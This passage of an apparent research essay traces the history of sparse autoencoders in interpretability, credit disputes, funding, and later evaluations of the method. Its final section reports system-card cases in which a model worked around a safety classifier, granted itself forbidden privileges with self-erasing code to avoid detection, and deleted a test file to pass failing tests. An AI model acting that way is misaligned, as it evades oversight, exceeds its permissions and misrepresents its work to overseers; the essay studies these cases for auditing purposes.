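Bricken's move to Anthropic also had little to do with the report. On the podcast, he said he met Hume by chance at a conference while Anthropic was working on its SoLU activation function. Bricken was studying sparsity in networks, which had a lot in common with that project. He shared drafts with Hume, and this led to the residency. He still had to go through the normal interviews, so Anthropic had probably decided to hire him before the report appeared.

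Bricken thought that without that meeting he would probably still have applied to Anthropic, but at least a year later, which would have been after *Towards Monosemanticity* came out. The chance conversation may therefore have affected Anthropic's timing more than the report did, although Hume's team was already experimenting and someone else there might have taken up autoencoders.

### A link to the academic work

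Bricken's time at Berkeley also links Anthropic to the academic researchers more directly than its citations do. From September 2022 to January 2023, Bricken worked there with Olshausen, who had co-written the 2021 paper on dictionary learning in a transformer. Bricken said on the podcast that they worked on sparse coding, which he described as "literally what we've been doing since" at Anthropic.

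This is good evidence that the academic tradition influenced Anthropic's general approach. It is weaker evidence that the 2021 paper did, because Bricken did not say whether the paper came up. It also does little to explain why Anthropic chose autoencoders, since Yun, Olshausen and their colleagues had used an iterative solver. Anthropic might have stayed with classic dictionary learning if Olshausen's influence had been decisive.

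### What Anthropic took from the report

Whatever first led Anthropic to autoencoders, it later used parts of Conjecture's report. The clearest example is Conjecture's measure, mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). Anthropic's measure was based on the distance between true and learned directions. Hume liked that MMCS ran from 0 to 1, which made it easier to understand. In May 2023, Anthropic reported MMCS scores for its dictionaries and credited Sharkey and colleagues with introducing the measure.

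The report may also have affected which questions the team worked on. Hume wrote that Anthropic had not looked at any of Conjecture's three methods for choosing a dictionary's size, and called the choice of size one of the important unsolved problems. In May the team cited those methods, judged that the answer was still not obvious, and proposed its own measure based on total information. The team had already been looking for a bend in its loss plots and would probably have reached the question anyway, but its May proposal responds directly to the report.

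Bricken also repeated Conjecture's artificial-data experiment. Cunningham and Smith mention this in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, so it must have happened by 2 June 2023, but they do not give a date or describe the results. A successful replication would have given Bricken a reason to argue for the method within Anthropic, but it could equally have been a routine check of a method the team was already using.

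By May, Anthropic also associated sparse autoencoders with Conjecture. Henighan and Chris Olah attributed the setup to Sharkey and colleagues, although Hume had described similar experiments at Anthropic months earlier. But Anthropic had published nothing on autoencoders for them to cite, and citing the report was proper whether or not it had influenced them.

Taken together, this is strong evidence that the report gave Anthropic a better measure and experiments to check its work against, but the evidence that it changed Anthropic's choice of method is much weaker.

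Anthropic may also have been the report's most active user in early 2023. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* that they had not had much time for the project since December. Other outsiders seem to have begun using the method only in June, judging by the posts that link to the report. Six posts about it then appeared in less than seven weeks, including those by Cunningham and Smith.

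### Anthropic's credit statement

Bricken and colleagues write that Sharkey and colleagues "deserve credit" for focusing on sparse autoencoders, which is credible because it favours another group. Their claim to have been exploring the method in parallel favours Anthropic, but Hume's comment supports it. Bricken and colleagues do not say whether Conjecture's focus persuaded them to concentrate on the method too, so neither statement shows whether Conjecture influenced them. When they explain their choice elsewhere in the paper, they call their autoencoder "similar to" Conjecture's and then give only technical reasons.

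Just before the credit statement, Bricken and colleagues mistakenly write that the report applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer, when Conjecture's model had six layers. The mistake makes the earlier work look less ambitious than it was and more like Anthropic's own experiment, which did use one layer. It may have come from the report's description of its method as a "single layer autoencoder", or from its main text, which shows results for only one layer of the language model.

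Bricken had commented on the report and repeated its main experiment, so the error doesn't show that Anthropic had ignored it. The error does suggest that nobody carefully checked this part of the paper against the report. The credit statement is therefore a better guide to how Anthropic's researchers saw Conjecture's contribution than to the details of Conjecture's work.

### Comments on drafts

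Feedback went in both directions before publication. Bricken commented on Conjecture's report in 2022, and by May 2023 Sharkey and colleagues had given Anthropic comments on its dictionary learning work. Cunningham, Smith, Huben and Ewart, who wrote the independent paper with Sharkey, then commented on *Towards Monosemanticity*. Anthropic thanked them and others for detailed feedback that it said had greatly improved its work.

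These last comments probably came too late to affect Anthropic's choice of method, because a paper about sparse autoencoders already existed by then. But they affect how to read Huben's remark, three days after publication, that both teams were pleasantly surprised. Huben must have learned of Anthropic's work before it was published. Cunningham and Smith had known since at least June that Bricken was working on the same experiment, and anyone who read the discussion below the December report could have seen Hume's comment.

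The two papers are therefore not independent replications. Their agreement is still good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that both teams would have chosen it without contact.

In its acknowledgements, Anthropic also thanked Steven Bills and Nick Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's method for describing neurons. So at least some of the researchers behind that method saw Anthropic's results before publication, months before OpenAI announced its dictionary for GPT-4. OpenAI could have learned from Anthropic's paper early, but the acknowledgements don't show that anyone started a project because of it.

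### Cunningham's move

The independent group's clearest later influence on Anthropic came when Cunningham joined the company. The September 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues listed his affiliations as EleutherAI and MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. By 21 May 2024 he was at Anthropic and was a co-author, with Bricken and Hume, of Templeton and colleagues' paper on Claude 3 Sonnet.

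Cunningham kept working on problems he had studied before the move. In August 2024, he and two colleagues published a note in Anthropic's research updates on how to evaluate whether dictionary features are interpretable. He had studied the same question in July 2023, when he scored the features in Pythia-70M.

Cunningham's move to Anthropic cannot explain anything in the October 2023 paper, since Cunningham was still working elsewhere shortly before it appeared. But from 2024 on, the independent researchers' contribution can no longer be neatly separated from Anthropic's. Cunningham had already applied the method to a model with several layers and to the residual stream, and Anthropic needed to do both for Sonnet. Anthropic gave its own technical reasons for using the residual stream, so Cunningham's experience may not have decided that choice.

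### What the participants concluded

The participants have been cautious about saying who influenced whom. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben left open how directly the December report had inspired Anthropic. Huben could not tell despite having worked with Sharkey and read Anthropic's paper before publication.

Sharkey later guessed that the report had probably advanced Anthropic's superposition research agenda by between 0.1 months (about three days) and 4 months. He did not explain how he had arrived at the range.

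A low minimum makes sense because Sharkey had replied to Hume's comment and so knew that Anthropic was already training autoencoders. Sharkey also had some reason to overstate the report's importance, but did not. The estimate is still a guess from outside Anthropic, and it covers the whole research agenda, not only Anthropic's paper. It also doesn't settle how much credit such a gain would justify.

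One reviewer of the December report first described it as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. After someone pointed out the dates, the reviewer changed this to say that Anthropic had built on the report. That order is correct, but Huben could not confirm that the report directly influenced Anthropic's work.

### The missing months of 2023

The published evidence does not document Anthropic's decision to concentrate on sparse autoencoders. On 24 May 2023, the team still wanted a method that combined the advantages of an autoencoder with the reliability of classic dictionary learning. Its July update did not discuss the subject. On 4 October, it published a long paper based on sparse autoencoders.

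The paper's technical reasons explain why this was a sensible choice, but not what changed after May. The best-supported explanation is that Bricken and Adly Templeton made autoencoders more reliable. The contributions statement credits them with testing many settings, improving the algorithm, introducing the restarts for dead features and showing how much the amount of data mattered. This work addressed the fragility that had worried the team in May.

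Smith's and Cunningham's July posts came out during the same months as Anthropic's own work, and Bricken and colleagues cite them. Seeing interpretable features in a public language model could have made Anthropic more willing to commit to the method. This is consistent with the dates, but there is no direct evidence for it.

Dated internal documents could resolve most of these questions. Anthropic's code history would show when someone there first trained a sparse autoencoder, and whether that was before Conjecture's draft began to circulate. Bricken's comments on the draft would show whether he already planned to use the L1 version. The team's notes from June to September 2023 would be the most useful evidence about the final choice, especially if they directly compare autoencoders with classic dictionary learning. Hume, Henighan and Bricken could also describe what happened, but notes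 from the time would be more reliable than what they remember now that the method is famous.

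## Turning the record into credit and counterfactual influence

People who argue about credit for sparse autoencoders are often answering different questions. They can use dates to determine who published first, once they agree on what counts as the result. Of the groups in this dispute, Subramanian and colleagues were first with a sparse autoencoder on word vectors, Yun and colleagues with a dictionary for a transformer, Sharkey and colleagues with a sparse autoencoder on a transformer, and Anthropic with one on a production model.

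Whether a group did good work depends only on the work. Cunningham's group compared its features with four other kinds of direction, and that comparison would be just as careful if someone else had published the same one a month earlier. Anthropic's remark that Sharkey and colleagues deserve credit is praise for the quality of their work.

Estimating how much later the result would have come without a particular group means making a claim about events that did not happen. Excellent work can have almost no counterfactual influence if another team is about to publish the same result, and a rough blog post can have a lot. Dividing the total influence among the contributors also requires a rule, and we can't get that rule from evidence about 2022 and 2023.

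Scientists give credit anyway, mostly by citing each other. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 1,611 races in structural biology, in which separate teams had worked out the same molecule's structure before either published. The losing paper got 44% of the pair's citations, so the penalty for coming second was much smaller than scientists fear. When a well-known laboratory beat a little-known one, it got 65% of the citations, but when the little-known laboratory won, it got only 46%.

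The independent group published first but was the less famous team in 2023. If the same pattern held, it would get slightly less than half of the attention even if its paper were equally good. The field did not ignore the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which has 1,062 citations according to MATS, the training programme Cunningham attended. But citations partly reflect fame, so they are poor evidence of what each team contributed.

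### Discoveries made more than once

Sociologists have collected cases of independent discovery for a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 in 1922. Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, assembled 264 in 1961, according to lecture slides by the economist Carolyn Stein. Merton suggested that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. *Classics in Historiography of Science* explains that he still allowed for genius, because one exceptional scientist can do the work of many lesser ones and so make discoveries sooner.

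Lists like these show that duplication happens, but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure it and finds that another team independently reaches the same result in roughly 2–3% of research projects. If an abandoned idea had a 2–3% chance of being rediscovered each year, it would have a 54–67% chance of still being unpublished after 20 years. Ideas that look important in advance attract more people, and at 10% a year that chance falls to 12%. The ideas most likely to go unpublished for that long are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

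Few people followed up Yun and colleagues' paper on dictionary learning for language models in the year and a half after it appeared. Then *Toy Models* listed the method as a possible remedy for a problem that safety researchers cared about, and within about three months two teams were training sparse autoencoders. In 2021, a result in this area might have been many years away, but by the end of 2022 someone would probably have found it within a few years.

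The split between academic and safety researchers may have lengthened the earlier wait. Clancy describes a much deeper split between Soviet and American mathematicians during the Cold War. When it ended, one American got help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, because Soviet researchers had worked a lot on such problems.

Independent discovery is a problem for the most natural measure of influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the contribution. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) uses the example of calculus. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented it without the other, so each has a counterfactual influence of zero, although between them they produced the whole result. Such an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause was enough to bring it about.

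The same measure can also assign too much credit. Suppose two donors each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. If either donor had not given, the project would have done no good, so each can claim all 15 units.

A second discovery gives a result another chance to be noticed and helps to confirm it. Many published findings go unnoticed until someone makes them again, and Yun and colleagues' paper is a fair example. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called the argument that all but one of the discoverers in a case like calculus were superfluous "logically air-tight and sociologically false". The argument assumes that a discovery only has to be made once for other scientists to take it up.

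### A rule for dividing the total

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a way to divide a joint result so that the shares add up to the whole. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, in every possible order. Each one's share is the average of what they add when they join. For n contributors, the share of contributor i is

φᵢ = the sum, over every group S that leaves out i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

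Here v(S) is the value that the group S would produce on its own, and |S| is the number of its members. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the result is a public demonstration that sparse autoencoders find describable features in a language model, and its value is how many months earlier it arrives than it would have with neither Anthropic nor the independents. Suppose also that Anthropic alone would have brought it forward by 22 months, the independents alone by 18, and the two together by 24.

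The 24-month gain would have been 2 months smaller without the independents and 6 months smaller without Anthropic. These differences add up to 8 months. The other 16 count toward neither team's marginal contribution, because either team would have gained them without the other.

| Order of joining | Anthropic adds | Independents add |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic first | 22 | 2 |
| Independents first | 6 | 18 |
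| Average (Shapley share) | 14 | 10 |

With two contributors, the rule credits each team with the months only it could have saved, plus half of the 16 months that either would have saved. So it can be true both that the independents saved two months and that they deserve credit for 10 of the 24.

Sempere defends the rule because its shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and anyone who never adds anything gets nothing. It also makes no difference who joined first, which Sempere equates with a mathematical condition called linearity. Only one formula has all these properties. Ignoring the order seems right for this dispute, because otherwise either side could treat its own work as given and count only what the other added. Anthropic could say that outsiders added only two months, and the independents could say that Anthropic added only six.

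Sempere also recommends using Shapley values to make decisions. Suppose each of the two donors could instead fund a separate project that costs $1,000 and does 10 units of good. If both want to maximize their counterfactual influence, they will choose the shared project, because each can claim all 15 of its units, even though two separate projects would do 20 in total. A donor who counts only a Shapley share gets 7.5 units from the shared project and 10 from a separate one, and so chooses the separate project, which is the better choice.

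*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cases of cooperation, but people do dispute it. If one donor has already paid for half of a shared project, a second donor might do 15 units of good by completing it and only 10 by giving elsewhere. A simple Shapley calculation credits the second donor with only 7.5 units for completing the project, so a donor who followed it would give elsewhere and do less good. The philosopher Derek Parfit had made a similar objection to the idea that people should maximise their share of what a group achieves.

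Defenders reply that a payment already made is part of the background, so the second donor should count all 15 units. That gives the right advice, but someone then has to judge what belongs in the background, and the rule was attractive partly because it avoided that judgement. Shapley shares are more useful for dividing credit afterwards than for deciding what to do when others' plans are already fixed.

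### Which guesses matter

All three figures in the example are guesses about worlds that nobody observed. Only the independents' marginal contribution has something like an estimate from a participant. Sharkey guessed that the December report advanced Anthropic's agenda by 0.1 to 4 months, which covers only part of the independents' work but gives a range to try. If the total stays at 24 and the independents' own figure at 18, lowering Anthropic's solo figure from 23.9 to 20 raises the independents' marginal contribution from 0.1 to 4 months. This fortyfold increase raises their Shapley share by only about a fifth, from 9.05 to 11.

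The figure of 18 matters much more, and it depends on what "without Anthropic" means. The independents took their problem from *Toy Models*, which Anthropic published. If removing Anthropic also removes that paper, the independents might have gained only 4 months by themselves. Their share would then fall to 3, and Anthropic's would rise to 21. Giving the independents nearly half the credit assumes that *Toy Models* was a common starting point. That assumption is reasonable for the narrow question of who developed sparse autoencoders, but generous to the independents for the wider question.

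The Shapley shares, unlike the marginal contributions, also depend on a guess about when someone else would have produced the result without either team. OpenAI had a large dictionary for GPT-4 by June 2024, though its researchers built on Anthropic's work. If someone else would have produced the result 12 months after the real date instead of 24, all three figures drop by 12. The marginal contributions are still 6 and 2, but the Shapley shares become 8 and 4, and the independents' part of the total falls from 42% to 33%.

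How far the independent researchers brought the result forward depends on how it is defined. Smith's July posts on Pythia-70M appeared more than two months before Anthropic's paper. If those posts count as the demonstration, the independent researchers brought it forward by that much without influencing Anthropic. If a demonstration requires a paper with systematic comparisons, their lead was 19 days.

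Shares also depend on how people group the contributors. In an example of Sempere's, a charity sends reminders that lead another 500,000 people to use a government's vaccination service. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. Counting Conjecture's authors and the Pythia group separately can also change the shares here, even though the history is the same. If neither would have gained any time without the other, and the rest of the example is unchanged, each gets 3.67 months. Together they then get 7.33 months instead of 10, and Anthropic gets 16.67 instead of 14.

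Adding the academics as a third party raises the number of guesses needed from three to seven, one for each possible combination of contributors. The table shows the shares, in months, under three invented assumptions.

| Assumption about the academics | Anthropic | Independents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| They made no difference and would not have reached the result themselves | 14 | 10 | 0 |
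| They would have gained 6 months alone, but added nothing to either team | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| They would have gained nothing alone, but neither team could have succeeded without them | 5.67 | 3.67 | 14.67 |

The middle assumption might suit Yun and colleagues, who had a working method but little documented influence on either team. It gives them a share of the credit as a possible substitute, even though removing their work would have delayed nothing. The last assumption fits Olshausen and Field better, since every later group used their formulation of the problem. But the inventors of the transformer and the people who built the graphics cards were also indispensable. The formula has no cutoff, so whoever uses it has to decide which earlier work counts as common property.

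### What the grants paid for

A funder needs to know what its money changed, which is a narrower question than who deserves credit. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the Long Term Future Fund supported Smith and that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, supported Huben. AI Safety Support funded Cunningham's place in the MATS programme. The cloud company CoreWeave provided computing resources through EleutherAI, and OpenAI gave credits for the models that described and scored the features.

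*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Long Term Future Fund had paid Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, or $160,000 if that means four full payments. The fund also supported Cunningham for the same work, but the paper doesn't say how much Cunningham or Huben received. For comparison, Open Philanthropy gave Neel Nanda $70,000 for independent research on interpretability.

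According to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the Long Term Future Fund had also given MATS $316,000 in June 2022. That grant supported a whole programme and came months before the December report, so it does not belong in the cost of this paper.

At Smith's rate, four months of stipends for the project's three main researchers would total $80,000. This leaves out computing, Sharkey's supervision and the earlier work at Conjecture, and the other two may have been paid at different rates. Still, the Pythia work was probably cheap by the standards of AI research.

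The stated purpose of Smith's listed grant was to build language-model tools that would help alignment researchers by giving feedback and generating content. Smith turned to sparse autoencoders only afterwards, so the fund can claim some credit for choosing Smith but less for foreseeing the method.

A grant can have much less influence than the paper it supports. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the paper brought the result forward by two months, but the same work had a 50% chance of appearing on time without the grant because the researcher would have found other money or lived on savings. The grant's expected influence is then one month. The funder should also subtract the good its next-best project would have done with the money. But a stipend can support several projects and start a career, so its total influence can exceed that of any one paper.

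Other funders complicate this. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $1 million on mosquito nets. If it had not, a government agency would have spent $500,000 on them, and the agency has no other use for that money. The charity's counterfactual influence is $500,000 and the agency's is zero. Their Shapley shares are $750,000 and $250,000, so the agency gets some credit for having been ready to pay. There is no record of whether any other funder was ready to support Smith in this way.

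The funders of the Pythia work also overlapped. As Bergal and colleagues note, Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the Long Term Future Fund's money in 2022. If both organisations claimed full credit for the paper, they would count some of the same dollars twice.

How credit should be split between a funder and a researcher depends partly on which was harder to find. Sempere calculates that if three equally suitable applicants who would otherwise be idle apply for one funded position, the organisation offering it gets 75% of the value and each applicant gets 8.3%. The Long Term Future Fund accepted about 19% of applications between May 2023 and March 2024, so money was limited. But the rejected applicants may not have been able to do what Smith and Cunningham did, and that ability may have been scarcer than the money.

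### Benefits other than speed

The two 2023 papers would have supported each other even if they had come out on the same day, so counting months leaves out much of what a second team provides. Merton thought of this as useful redundancy. A field that relies on a single laboratory has no protection against that laboratory's mistakes.

The independent group's code was also public, so a student with one graphics card could download a Pythia model and train a dictionary in an afternoon. Some of the people who did so may have later produced other work, which an estimate of Anthropic's delay would not count.

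The grants also trained researchers. Zhang and colleagues believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders, and Cunningham was one of them. Hiring them was good for scaling the method because it gave them access to Anthropic's models, but it left fewer outside experts to check the company's claims.

That outside check is perhaps the benefit a laboratory is least able to provide for itself. Huben could question Anthropic's claims about Sonnet but could test very little without access to the model. Independent expertise is worth more when companies also let outsiders examine their models, and a grant to a researcher does not buy that access.

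### Should funders have left it to the laboratories?

There is a good argument that they should. Anthropic was already working on sparse autoencoders, had far more money than any independent team, and had strong reasons to continue. Donations for AI safety are limited, and research on questions that no company will study might not happen without them. On this view, even a successful project can be a poor use of a grant if it produces a result only two months before a company would have.

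A senior figure in AI safety raised a related objection when Zhang circulated a private draft praising the independent work. This person thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable, because the two papers appeared at about the same time and only Anthropic's gave enough evidence for other researchers to build on. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing. The objection is too harsh on the independent paper, which Bricken and colleagues cited in support of their own results. It is also mostly about quality, so a funder could accept it and still think a second, cheaper attempt was worth paying for.

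The fund later moved partly towards the opposing view. It raised its standard for grants in mechanistic interpretability because other organisations were now funding and hiring in the field. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of that interest to recent advances, including some by the fund's own grantees, so the early grants may have helped make later ones less necessary.

Merton's warning about "wasteful duplication" is the best defence of the early grants. When several people make a discovery, it looks inevitable afterwards, but nobody counts those who tried and failed. If funders had supported only one team, the discovery might not have come for some time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory has a 60% chance of making a method work, an outside team has a 40% chance, and one team's failure makes the other's no more likely. Supporting both raises the chance of at least one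 success from 60% to 76%. Real teams that try the same method tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain would be smaller. But a funder who counts only the months saved, after both teams have succeeded, will miss this benefit.

What funders could have known at the time also matters. Hume's comment had made the overlap with Anthropic public in December 2022, but by May 2023 the company had published no results with sparse autoencoders on a real language model. Paying a few people to try the same method on public models was a sensible bet then, assuming that faster progress was worth having. By the end of 2023 it was a weaker bet, because another small team training another dictionary would have added little. Funding comparisons with simpler methods could do more, since a company promoting its own technique has less reason to run them.

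## Whether the method was worth speeding up

Getting a method two months early is worth about two extra months of using it, less the value of whatever researchers put aside to work on it. When funders paid for the Pythia work in 2023, nobody knew what sparse autoencoders would be good for. By 2025 large public dictionaries were available, and several teams compared them with much simpler tools. The autoencoders did badly in most of those comparisons. They did better when researchers used them to look for things nobody had thought of in advance, and Anthropic now uses them when it examines models before release.

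### Random networks and random dictionaries

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared a trained one-layer transformer with a copy with shuffled weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* extends this control to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the weights, sometimes including the embeddings, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also tried the weights each model had before training. As a lower limit, they took a trained model and gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then tried to use each description to distinguish tokens that activated the feature from tokens that did not.

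In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the lower limit was near chance. The random versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, which is mildly reassuring about the independent group's 2023 results, since most of them came from that model.

A random network can have describable features because the text already has them. If the input is a sum of two features, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W, the result is a₁(Wd₁) + a₂(Wd₂). The multiplication changes the directions but not the coefficients, so an autoencoder can still find a feature that marks a rare word. Real layers do more than multiply, but in small experiments a random network with a ReLU also preserved the sparsity of its inputs.

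The scores could not detect one difference between the features. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few tokens.

Korznikov and colleagues varied the dictionary instead of the language model. They first made artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension, compared with two in the December 2022 report. About 20 features were active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four modern autoencoders they tried explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. The fourth, the design OpenAI had used on GPT-4, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, the OpenAI design recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly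 the most common ones. The success on artificial data in 2022 therefore does not show that the method works when there are many more features than dimensions.

On a real model, Gemma 2 2B, the partly random dictionaries that nearly matched fully trained ones were trained under the loosest of three restrictions. Each direction could move away from its random starting point as long as its cosine similarity to that point stayed at 0.8 or more. This leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction at that limit can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value.

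Dictionaries with completely fixed random directions did worse. In one comparison they explained 58% of the variance, against 85% for a trained dictionary, and they scored about 0.6 instead of 0.73 on causal editing. But they did as well as the trained dictionary when the test was to recognise a concept using the single best feature. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

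### Detecting a concept chosen in advance

A dictionary could be useful even if its features are not exactly the model's own. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this with probes, which are classifiers that detect a known property. If dictionary features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need less data and pick up fewer accidental patterns.

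They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Most experiments used Gemma 2 9B and Google DeepMind's public dictionaries for it. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared the results with those of five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including ordinary logistic regression.

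Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They asked whether this person would do better with autoencoder probes among the options. They chose this test because comparing the best of many autoencoder probes with the best baseline would have favoured whichever side had more attempts. The test doesn't work when the validation data is misleading, so for noisy labels and shifted data they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

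| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight loss overall |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No average gain |
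| Shifted data | Eight tasks with translated or otherwise altered text | Often worse than logistic regression |

One failure involved a feature for the phrase "living room". It detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On French translations it scored 0.64, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The feature's description was accurate for English, but the feature did not cover the concept in French.

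Bricken and others at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes in 2024, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, and the share on which autoencoders won rose from about 2% to 20%. They then built a better baseline that could also draw on the whole text, and the share fell to 9%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline, which discouraged them because they had wanted the autoencoders to win.

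Lewis Smith (not Logan Smith of the Pythia group), Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 on a task closer to safety. They wanted to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguise a request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

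A linear probe scored 0.999 on this new data. Single dictionary features did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training set well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the dictionaries further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activation also scored almost 0.05 lower on the new data, so the dictionary had discarded some of the relevant information.

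Smith and colleagues could not tell why the autoencoders did worse than the linear probe. The model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single feature for it. Or the model may have a single concept that the autoencoder learned badly, which better training could fix. The probe was already almost perfect on this test, so the autoencoders had no real chance to beat it, and the result does not show whether they would do better on a harder one.

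The two studies are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both studies relied mainly on the same family of dictionaries, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had helped build the shared dictionaries, so they had good reason to hope for better results.

### Finding what nobody had specified

Both teams found the dictionaries useful for something they had not set out to test. Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. A probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm, and the team was not sure it would have noticed without the dictionary.

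Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They also found a feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences and often did not match the labels in CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from the labels in a quarter of cases. On mislabelled sentences, this one feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

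The researchers could have used a baseline to find both problems. Logistic regression also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences, and when they ran the classifier for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they ran these checks after the dictionary had revealed the problems, so the results don't show that anyone would have found them using a baseline alone.

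*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic use, which the same five researchers had developed in earlier work. They train an autoencoder on vectors that represent whole texts, select the features that predict some outcome, and have a language model describe them. Applied to news headlines, the method gives hypotheses about what makes people click. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or directly asking a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

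The best-known discoveries about a language model itself come from circuit tracing, which Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic published in 2025. Cunningham and Bricken, each the first author of one of the two 2023 papers, were co-authors. Circuit tracing uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder. A transcoder uses the activation it receives to predict the output of a later layer, rather than to rebuild that activation, so its features describe steps in the computation.

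In one example, Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it" and whose second ends with "rabbit". Before Claude wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active. Changing these features confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme, and planning was one of the things Anthropic's team had hoped to find. In another example, the model added 36 and 59 by combining a feature for sums of roughly 40 and 50 with one for a final digit of 5. A probe could have tested for either mechanism only if someone had already guessed it.

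### Audits before release

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the 2025 safety report for that model, was the company's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (which show how features influence one another) and activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations).

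The most detailed examples are in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic examined transcripts in which earlier versions of the model had behaved badly, and compared dictionary features with a newer tool, the activation verbalizer, a model trained to put an activation into words.

In one transcript, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then left a way for the user to add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations became active as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of these. The verbalizer's output was more innocent and suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features were evidence that the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong. This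 is the clearest published case of dictionary features adding something that neither the text nor the verbalizer had shown. However, it was the classifier that caught the behaviour, by blocking the workaround as well.

In another case, the model gave itself forbidden privileges with code that erased itself afterwards. The model wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer described a "cleanup to avoid detection". Both tools indicated concealment, so the finding did not depend on the dictionary.

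The dictionary missed something important in a third case. The model had to fix failing tests without modifying any test files, but it deleted one. On about 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer's output suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge it, though the model never mentioned grading in its text. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active, but no feature for graders was. Anthropic suspected that its dictionaries might be too small to have learned one.

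This makes it hard to draw conclusions from a feature's absence. In another case from the card, the model came across a forbidden answer through an overly broad search. Anthropic took the lack of worrying features at that moment as a sign that it was an accident. That may be right, but a dictionary that can miss thoughts about a grader could also miss an intention to cheat.

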